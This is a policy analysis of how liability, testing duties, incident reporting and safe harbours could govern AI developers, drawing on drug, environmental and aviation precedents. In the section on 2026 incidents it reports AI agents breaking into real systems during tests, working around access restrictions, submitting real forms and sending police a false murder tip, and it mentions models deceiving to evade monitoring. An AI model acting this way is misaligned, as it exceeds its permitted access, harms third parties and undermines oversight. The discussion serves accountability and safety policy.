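Drug companies spend years on trials because they can't sell a drug without them. The same companies often ignore their duty to report the results, which is much cheaper to meet but enforced only by a fine. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that companies must generally submit the results of a covered trial to a public website within a year of its primary completion date, even if the results are bad or the drug isn't approved.

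An FDA analysis found no submitted results for 29.6% of eligible studies, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). The maximum fine is about $10,000 a day, so a year's delay could cost about $3.65 million. But FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reports that, as of spring 2026, the agency had sent only 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists no fine for Mezzion Pharma, which received a formal notice in January 2026.

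In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of the duty, describing this as an extra chance to comply before it considered further action (FDA, 2026). If eight of them had to pay for a full year's delay, the average expected fine would be about $13,000. Raising the maximum to $100,000 a day would lift that to only $130,000. The FDA would do better to fine a few large companies soon after the deadline, since others would notice.

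### Does liability stop useful products?

Critics of liability often say that it discourages innovation, and medical implants offer one of the best tests of that claim. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

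Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because their failures might have reduced demand for them. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Implant patents by American inventors also fell relative to those by foreign inventors, who could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. This suggests that the shortage of materials, not a general fear of implants, caused much of the fall.

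The lost devices cost society an estimated $4.1 billion a year at least, without subtracting any gains in safety. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. The published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), again found a large effect on implants but no significant effect on polymer patents.

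Galasso and Luo suggest that suppliers of general-purpose inputs in AI could react like DuPont. A frontier developer that earned little from hospitals might ban its customers from using its model there. But DuPont supplied a polymer for a product that someone else had designed and could do little to make that product safer, whereas a frontier developer can change how its model behaves. The study is therefore a good argument for protecting suppliers who can't prevent the harm, but a much weaker one for protecting model developers.

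Their later work makes liability look less harmful. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Companies facing mass lawsuits introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected category while the litigation lasted, typically seven years. The rate then recovered, and product introductions in other categories didn't fall. Devices introduced after the lawsuits also had fewer and less severe reported problems. A seven-year slowdown would matter more in AI, where a company could miss many generations of models.

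### What approval delays cost

Requiring approval before sale also causes deaths, because it delays effective drugs. If a new heart drug would save 5,000 lives a year, a trial that delays it by a year leads to 5,000 deaths, though nobody can identify the people who would have lived. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), Justice Marshall wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the approval rule applied even to terminally ill cancer patients who wanted Laetrile, an unproven treatment.

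The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews, partly funded by company fees since 1992, had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the losses from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years. This is strong evidence for hiring enough reviewers, but less so for accepting weaker trials, because reviews became faster without a formal cut in the evidence companies had to provide.

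In February 2026 the FDA announced that it would normally require one rigorous study instead of two to approve a new drug, according to Associated Press' *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026). The second study was there to show that the first result wasn't a fluke. Over the previous five years, the agency had already approved about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs on a single study. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, accepts that the change may speed up access but worries about the strength of the evidence. Wu (2026) reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* that the agency is also trying to get medicines into human trials sooner.

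### Could AI developers prove safety in the same way?

A drug trial has an agreed endpoint, such as survival or blood sugar, but there is no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk. A developer would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to show statistically, from experience alone, that the yearly chance of one was below 1%. It would therefore have to use an indirect measure, such as how much a model helps non-experts with dangerous laboratory work.

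The FDA approves some drugs for serious illnesses on indirect evidence of benefit, then requires companies to confirm the benefit after sale. For example, it has approved HIV drugs because they lowered the amount of virus in the blood. Doctors could check whether patients with less virus lived longer, but nobody can yet check how well an AI test score predicts a catastrophe. Waiting until after release for confirmation could also be disastrous.

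Models also change too quickly for approval before sale. A drug company must show that the product it sells is the one it tested, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks, and customers can give the model new tools between updates. A model could be replaced before a review of 6 to 12 months is finished. Drug law lets makers of generic drugs rely on earlier evidence if they show that their version works in the body in the same way. A regulator could allow something similar for small model updates, but a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, and no standard test can show that two versions are equally safe.

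Some of the most dangerous uses of an AI model may happen before it goes on sale. An unapproved drug stored in a laboratory endangers hardly anyone, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so requiring approval before sale would have been too late to prevent the attack. A more useful precedent is the earlier step in drug regulation, when a company describes its planned trial to the regulator and waits 30 days before giving anyone the drug. An AI developer could likewise need permission before giving a new model internet access or letting it run much of the company's own research. A 30-day wait is short enough to be practical, provided the regulator has staff who can understand the plan.

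The largest difference between drugs and AI is who bears the risk. A patient who takes a drug usually gets both its benefits and its side effects, and can refuse it. So it makes sense for the FDA to approve a cancer drug that kills some patients but saves many more. With AI, a customer may save an hour's work while a stranger bears a small share of the risk of a pandemic. An AI regulator could still compare total benefits with total risks, but it would be deciding how much danger some people may impose on others, which it couldn't learn from clinical trials.

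## How penalties affect what developers test for and report

A drug company can't sell a drug without test results, but an AI developer in the United States can usually release a model without checking it for a particular danger. The threat of damages may discourage the developer from checking, because if the model later causes a disaster, records showing that the developer knew of the danger will be among the victims' best evidence.

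### When it is cheaper not to know

In the running example, a model carries a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and its developer has $2 billion to lose. Suppose a test would reveal the danger, and courts apply a negligence standard. If the developer never ran the test, victims would struggle to show that it should have known about the danger. Their chance of winning might be 10%, and the developer would expect to pay $2 million a year. If it ran the test, recorded the danger and released the model anyway, the victims' chance might be 60%, and the expected payment would be $12 million a year. Adding the safeguard would end the developer's liability but cost $20 million.

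The developer therefore does best by not testing. Even a free test would add $10 million a year to its expected damages, and it would make nobody safer, because ignoring the result would still be cheaper than acting on it. The test leaves the developer worse off because there would be proof that it ignored the result, whereas a decision-maker can normally ignore free information without harm.

A richer company can face the same problem. A developer able to pay the full $10 billion would expect to pay $10 million a year if it hadn't tested and $60 million if it ignored a bad result. If it knew about the danger, it would spend $20 million on the safeguard to avoid the larger penalty. But it would rather not find out, because the $10 million it expects to pay without testing is less than the cost of the safeguard.

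In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) compared how liability rules affect a company's decision to investigate risks. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm whether or not it knew of the risk, so it gains from any test that would help it prevent the harm cheaply. Under negligence, a company has good reason to investigate if courts consider what a sensible investigation would have revealed, but less reason if they consider only what it actually knew, because ignorance is then a defence.

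If courts treated a developer that hadn't tested like one that had ignored a documented danger, the rich developer would expect to pay $60 million a year without a test, so it would test and buy the safeguard. The developer with $2 billion would expect to pay $12 million whether or not it tested. It would have no financial reason to avoid the test, but still none to fix what the test found.

Even under strict liability, a developer can still be worse off for knowing about a risk. Internal records can help victims prove that the model caused their losses, and a history of ignored warnings could justify punitive damages.

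This arithmetic leaves out other reasons developers have to test. Customers ask for test results, and engineers need to know how a model fails in order to improve it. Frontier developers regularly publish unflattering findings about their own models, so fear of lawsuits doesn't stop all testing. It is more likely to discourage tests that have little commercial value and could reveal something very expensive to fix.

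### A duty to test needs a duty to act

A legislature could fine developers for not testing. Skipped tests can be fairly easy to detect because a developer either has test records or doesn't. Suppose the test costs $1 million, the fine for skipping it is $25 million, and officials catch 80% of developers that skip it. The expected fine is then $20 million a year.

That makes the developer with $2 billion test, but the developer then files the results and releases the model unchanged. To get the safeguard as well, the legislature needs a second fine for ignoring a documented danger. If this fine is $20 million and the developer has a 50% chance of paying it, it adds $10 million a year to the expected cost of ignoring the danger.

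| Developer's choice | Yearly cost with no duty | With a duty to test | With duties to test and act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $2 million | $22 million | $22 million |
| Test and ignore the danger | $13 million | $13 million | $23 million |
| Test and buy the safeguard | $21 million | $21 million | $21 million |

The fine for ignoring a danger would fail without a duty to test, because the developer could still pay $2 million a year by staying ignorant. A law that severely punishes developers for ignoring known dangers, but doesn't require them to test for dangers, gives an advantage to developers that don't test.

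A developer can also satisfy a duty to test by choosing an easy test, which is harder to do when outside evaluators choose the tests. On 3 December 2026, the White House's AI task force and company leaders agreed on an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadline is part of a nonbinding accord, so a developer that misses it does not break the law.

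Requiring companies to publish what they learn can discourage testing too. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that mandatory disclosure is better once a company has the information, because consumers can use it. But a company that can stay silent about bad results has less to lose by testing, so voluntary disclosure may lead to more testing and sometimes to a better outcome overall. The same trade-off arises under negligence. Under strict liability, companies in the model will pay for the harm anyway, so they don't mind revealing risks, and the two disclosure rules work equally well.

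Polinsky and Shavell studied products that harm their buyers. When a product harms other people, disclosure helps them mainly if a regulator acts on it. A duty to test would answer most of the objection to mandatory disclosure, because the company could no longer choose to remain ignorant of the risks.

### What California requires developers to report

Testing before release won't reveal every problem, so governments also need to hear about failures afterwards. In 2024 the United States had no concerted policy for collecting reports of AI incidents, according to Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. California's SB 53 has since created a reporting duty, though a narrow one. As the law firm Goodwin explains, a "critical safety incident" includes:

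- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can cover an event that hurts nobody, and the statute excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not trigger the reporting duty if no one had yet died or been injured. A regulator would want to know about that theft immediately, while there was still a chance of recovering the copy.

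A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the limit is 24 hours. In the report, the developer must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

Both deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one. Members of the public can also submit reports, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise includes users and victims as possible sources of information. Their reports don't depend on whether the developer looks for incidents, but they can't cover incidents that only the developer could have seen.

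SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly summaries. These rules reduce the chance that a competitor or journalist will get a report, but they don't keep it from the attorney general, who can sue the developer and may therefore be the reader it fears most.

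### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees who know that their company ignored a test result can make it harder for the company to hide it. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees for reporting that they reasonably believe their company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that a large developer has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated team may not qualify.

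Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made the report monthly and inform its officers and directors quarterly, except those the report accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to Goodwin, the employee must show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. Putting this burden on the company helps employees because the company controls most of the evidence about why it dismissed someone. Employees who win can also recover their lawyers' fees.

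Whistleblowers could strengthen the incentive not to test if they revealed only test results that developers had ignored. Suppose these disclosures raised the victims' chance of winning from 60% to 80%. For the developer with $2 billion, the cost of ignoring a documented danger would rise from $12 million to $16 million a year, while the cost of not knowing about the danger would stay at $2 million. Whistleblower protection therefore needs to cover employees who report that the company refused to test. SB 53 protects them only if the refusal breaks the company's own safety plan or another part of the law, or creates a danger serious enough to report.

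### The incidents of 2026

Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds* that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July showed deep flaws in both the labs' security and the government's oversight of AI. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

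That review covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, but missed some. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in which one of its models had broken into a real system. The break-in dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had its Claude model examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

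On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute published its own account of a test of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An outside tester can report such behaviour even when the developer would prefer not to disclose it.

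Further disclosures followed on 9 October in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes models that exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around access restrictions. The submissions included the 20 visa applications and Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and told the agencies concerned.

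According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no homicide investigator received it. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic learned what had happened 72 days after the tip, and the notice followed nine days later. Even if SB 53 had covered the incident, the notice would have met its 15-day deadline. Harsher penalties for late reports would have done little to shorten the first 72 days. A duty to monitor tests that have internet access might have shortened them much more.

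### From threats to leniency

The White House's task force issued its October warning on the same day as Anthropic's disclosures. The task force said, "This notification and remediation process is not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026), but it named no penalty.

Its first formal meeting came six days later. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took charge of building a system for labs to warn the government about hacks, breaches and other problems. Participants didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

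The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that is broader than SB 53. Hoefer says it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses and asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate root causes. It would cover much of what happened in 2026, including many events that California's binding duty would miss.

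On 12 November the task force changed its approach and advised agencies to ease liability for 12 months. Eastland reported that officials made the change because the old enforcement standards might have a "chilling effect" on information sharing. The eased liability was for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026).

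Accounts differ on who would benefit. Eastland describes the change as an offer to AI developers, but Newsroom America refers to companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), similarly mentions providers of critical infrastructure. The difference matters because leniency for developers might reduce their reason to prevent attacks, while leniency for a hospital that reports an attack leaves that reason intact.

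The case for leniency is that a candid report can be used against the company that files it. Hoefer points out that it may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. If that risk led companies to report less, other developers would be left to repeat the same mistakes. The US law behind cyber information-sharing was also due to expire in December, which was a practical reason to act in November (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

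Two arguments support October's threats. A company may delay a report while it prepares its defence, leaving victims unable to protect themselves in the meantime, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to prevent the next incident. Anthropic made its main disclosures before both the October threats and the November offer, so its conduct isn't good evidence for either policy.

Forgiving past incidents is less risky than promising to forgive future ones. Developers can no longer prevent an incident that happened in July, so an amnesty could encourage them to report it without making them less careful, as long as they don't expect another amnesty. The November advice covers the following 12 months, so it might affect precautions as well as reporting. Its effect on lawsuits is limited because federal agencies can't waive claims that belong to private victims or state attorneys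 general.

### What a safe harbour should protect

A safe harbour shields a company from liability or penalties if it meets certain conditions, and lawmakers can make the shield narrow or wide.

| Protection for a developer that reports | What the developer still risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for making the report, but not for the harm | Fines and damages for the incident | Victims can use the report as evidence |
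| A reduced fine | The rest of the fine, and damages | Does nothing about private lawsuits |
| A ban on using the report in court | Fines and damages that others can prove without it | May hide important facts if it covers too much |
| Immunity for the whole incident | Lost customers and reputation | Removes most of the financial reason to take care |

Immunity for the act of reporting could, for example, protect a developer that reveals a customer's confidential information to warn the government. This immunity leaves the developer's incentive to prevent the incident almost unchanged, but it does little to reassure a developer that fears the report will be used as evidence against it.

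A reduced fine can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence. Suppose the developer in the running example has skipped the required safeguard, which carries a $50 million fine, and there is a 20% chance that officials will notice. Staying silent costs the developer $10 million on average, so it has no reason to report itself and pay the full $50 million. If reporting cuts the fine by 80%, to $10 million, the two options cost the same, and even a small added penalty for concealment makes reporting cheaper. The developer has as much reason to buy the safeguard as before, because skipping it still costs $10 million. Louis Kaplow and Shavell proved a general version of this result in 1994.

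Full immunity from the fine would remove the developer's financial reason to use the safeguard, even though officials would receive accurate reports of the danger. The developer could skip the safeguard every year, report that it had done so and pay no fine. It would save $20 million and expect to pay only $10 million more in damages. If the safe harbour covered damages too, the developer would keep the whole $20 million.

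A ban on using reports in court needs similar limits. If it covers only the report, victims can still demand the original test records, and the developer that ignored a documented danger might still face close to a 60% chance of liability. If the ban also covers the test results, that chance could fall to 10%. The developer would no longer lose by testing, but ignoring the result would cost it only $2 million a year in expected damages, far less than the safeguard would cost.

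US federal rules of evidence generally prevent a victim from using a repair made after an accident to prove a company's negligence, so that the fear of a lawsuit doesn't discourage repairs. The victim can still use other evidence of what the company did before the accident. A similar rule could protect AI incident reports, and pilots have long had limited protection for theirs.

### What happened when polluters reported themselves

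The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced fines for self-reporting since the 1990s. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and promptly fixes it can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. A company that finds the violation another way but meets the other conditions can have that part reduced by 75%. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm and many repeat violations.

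The agency can also recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. In the running example, the developer would have to hand over the $20 million it saved by skipping the safeguard, so it wouldn't profit from being careless and then reporting it.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) studied companies that used the policy. Regulators moved inspections and other enforcement resources away from the companies that reported themselves. Those companies still improved their legal compliance and environmental performance, so the regulators' trust seems justified. This is encouraging evidence that voluntary reports can identify companies that are seriously trying to police themselves.

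When a company reports its own violation and then pollutes less, leniency may not be the cause. Its managers may have reported the violation because they had already decided to improve. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that self-reported violations were often minor and frequently concerned paperwork instead of pollution. AI developers might also report harmless oddities and keep quiet about failures that could cost them billions.

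Short and Toffel's earlier study, from 2008, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure. Immunity from prosecution also increased reporting. Immunity therefore seems to have worked alongside the threat of enforcement, and there is little reason to expect the same response from companies that don't expect an inspection. The EPA could inspect a factory that never reported anything. The White House's task force has asked AI developers to be candid but has no such inspection system, so it may not find out which developers withheld information.

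## Aviation: certification, groundings and protected reporting

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the US government model its AI rules on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified outsiders would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model with unacceptable risks. Amodei compares AI to aircraft, cars and drugs because all are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear weapons material and need stricter rules.

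Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. That concern is fair, but it doesn't settle whether aviation law is a good model.

### How an aircraft gets permission to fly

Before an airline can use a new kind of airliner, the FAA must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. Each finished aircraft then needs its own certificate, which requires the manufacturer to confirm that the plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A separate FAA group decides how much training pilots need.

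Manufacturers often modify an old design instead of starting again. The 737 MAX was Boeing's 12th variation on an aircraft from 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. Amending a certificate avoids retesting parts that haven't changed, but officials have to notice when a small change matters.

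The FAA also lets some of a manufacturer's employees carry out checks on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need far more engineers to do all the work itself. But the manufacturer still pays them. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among five factors that House investigators blamed for the MAX's failures.

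Amodei proposes that either a government agency or government-approved private organisations test AI models. Private evaluators would be more independent than a developer's own staff, but a developer that chose and paid its evaluator could replace one that found too many problems. The government could assign evaluators itself, which would remove much of the pressure on them to overlook problems.

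In an emergency, the FAA can order airlines to fix a fault before the next flight, or ground every aircraft of one type. It can also suspend a company's or pilot's certificate immediately. The holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must decide within five days. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce would both issue an emergency order and decide the first appeal.

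### What Boeing didn't tell the FAA

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose pitch up during an extreme test manoeuvre. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. In 2015 it told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only during this manoeuvre, at high speed. Boeing later extended the software to nearly the whole speed range, including speeds around take-off and landing. According to the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), whose account Boeing accepted, the company told the FAA staff who assessed airworthiness about the change but not the group that decided on training.

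Boeing wanted the FAA to require only training that pilots could finish on a computer or tablet in a few hours. Simulator training would have cost airlines much more. AirInsight reported that Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price for each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training.

In November 2016 two Boeing pilots realised that the training group had outdated information. They didn't correct it, and one of them twice asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its report on the plane. As a result, the manuals and training materials that US airlines received didn't mention the software.

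On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases, faulty data from a single sensor made MCAS force the plane into repeated dives, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. House investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, although federal guidelines assumed four. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing was not legally required to share this result, but that the investigators thought it should have been.

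Part of the problem was that one FAA office had information that another needed. The same thing could happen with AI if different specialists tested for each of Amodei's four dangers. For example, a developer might tell the cybersecurity evaluators, but not the loss-of-control evaluators, that it had given a model new tools. A developer should have to tell every evaluator about significant changes it makes after testing.

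### When countries grounded the MAX

After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the fault, but it didn't ground the plane. In December 2018, about three months before the second crash, its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. That is roughly one every two or three years, so officials could easily have thought Boeing had time to rewrite the software.

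China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, because that crash resembled an earlier one. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA wanted stronger evidence of a common cause, and the United States grounded the plane on 13 March, when new evidence linked the two crashes.

Foreign regulators could protect their own passengers without waiting for the FAA to change its mind. No MAX crashed during those two days, but the episode is still an argument against letting only one authority stop an AI model, as Anthropic's draft bill would within the federal government.

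The June export controls on two Anthropic models resembled a grounding, since they made the company suspend foreign users' access, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). But the models had failed no established standard, whereas airlines and manufacturers know the rules an aircraft has to meet.

### Was it the fine or the grounding that hurt?

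In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Most of the $2.5 billion settlement was compensation. According to Michigan Public (2021), the deal let Boeing avoid a conviction that would have barred it from future government contracts.

| Boeing's gain or loss | Amount |
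|---|---|
| Savings from avoiding simulator training | $243.6 million |
| Criminal fine under the 2021 agreement | $243.6 million |
| Additional criminal fine under the 2025 agreement | $243.6 million |
| Compensation for victims' families under both agreements | $944.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines under the 2021 agreement | $1.77 billion |
| Boeing's January 2020 estimate of the cost of the grounding | $18.6 billion |

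The figures for the grounding and for airline compensation partly overlap, so the rows shouldn't be added together.

The first fine only matched what Boeing had saved. If Boeing had expected a 20% chance of paying, the fine would have needed to be about $1.2 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Even the combined fine of $487.2 million, which prosecutors called the legal maximum, would have been enough only if Boeing had expected at least a 50% chance of paying.

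The MAX grounding lasted 20 months, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*. Boeing estimated that the grounding cost it about $30 million a day, so the first fine equaled the cost of about eight days. The grounding therefore gave Boeing a much stronger reason to repair the MAX than the fine did.

But the risk of losing $18.6 billion did not prevent the deception. Withholding the information was a bad bet for Boeing if it raised the chance of such a loss by more than about 1.3 percentage points. The pilots who withheld it had different incentives. One wrote that if Boeing lost the cheaper training, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". Nobody would have praised him for preventing a crash that never happened. A larger fine on Boeing might not have changed his mind, but the deception would have been harder if someone else had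 checked what the company told the FAA.

The losses didn't fix the problems in Boeing's factories either. In January 2024, shortly before the three-year period ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of a MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight, as ch-aviation reported. That May, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to guard properly against fraud. Boeing had also disclosed that employees at its South Carolina factory had marked work as complete when it wasn't. Boeing relies on such records when it tells the FAA that a plane is safe to fly.

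A judge rejected Boeing's proposed guilty plea in December 2024. Under the 2025 agreement, prosecutors dropped the case and Boeing agreed in return to pay the second fine, give the families more compensation and spend $455 million on compliance and safety. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal did too little to hold Boeing accountable, according to FlightGlobal.

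Some of the families challenged the dismissal, but the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. In May 2026 it refused to rehear the case, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors had also charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. So neither the company nor the pilot has been convicted over the MAX.

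The FAA had a more flexible penalty. It stopped Boeing from certifying its own finished planes and limited production of the 737 to 38 a month. Jalopnik's *Judge Allows DOJ To Drop Criminal Charges Against Boeing Over Fatal Crashes* reports that in September 2025 the agency let Boeing certify planes again every other week, and that in October it raised the limit to 42. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many customers may use a developer's agents until the developer shows that its monitoring works. The developer would lose sales for as long as the problem continued, and nobody would have to prove a crime.

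### Why pilots report mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain in similar circumstances. Their company warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the FAA created a national reporting system after investigators of a 1974 crash found that information wasn't being shared.

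The FAA started the programme in April 1975, but decided that people would report more if they didn't have to send their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. That August it arranged for NASA to collect the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system works:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. To qualify for protection from penalties, they must do so within ten days of the violation, or of when they noticed it or should have noticed it.
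2. NASA looks for evidence of crimes and accidents. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing names.
3. For all other reports, NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a dated receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes identifying details from the report.
4. If the danger is urgent, NASA quickly sends the anonymous report to the FAA and others who need to know.
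5. NASA analyses the reports and publishes what it learns. The FAA can then change a procedure or correct a fault.

According to NASA, analysts include current and former pilots as well as retired controllers and mechanics, so they can often recognise a danger that an ordinary official would miss.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern crimes or accidents. It can still investigate a violation it discovers another way, but it won't fine the violator or suspend their certificate if they reported in time, the violation was accidental, and the FAA hasn't found them responsible for another violation in the previous five years. This exemption from penalties doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence.

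Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000, and the FAA has a 5% chance of discovering a mistake on its own. Staying silent costs the pilot $1,000 on average. Confessing to the FAA without protection could cost the full $20,000, while reporting an eligible mistake to NASA reduces the expected cost to zero. The pilot still has strong reasons to be careful, because the protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or accidents, and a crash would endanger the pilot too.

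People have sent NASA more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, and the FAA says NASA has never breached their confidentiality. It is harder to tell how many crashes the system has prevented. A report helps only if someone acts on it. In November 2018 a MAX captain used the system to complain that the flight manual was inadequate, but the plane stayed in service until the second crash.

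An AI version of aviation's protected reporting could help an engineer who accidentally connected a test to the internet and wanted to warn other developers. The reports would have to go to an agency that couldn't fine or sue anyone. California's incident reports lack this protection, because the office that receives them can share them with the attorney general.

Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but there are only a few frontier developers, so readers might guess the company even without its name. NASA's system protects people who make honest mistakes, so it is much weaker support for safe harbours that would protect a company after it knowingly skipped a safeguard.

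### What happened when older planes lost their liability cover

Until 1994, manufacturers of small private aircraft could be sued over planes they had built 50 years earlier. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25–35%. Liability may therefore have made flying more dangerous by making safer new planes too expensive.

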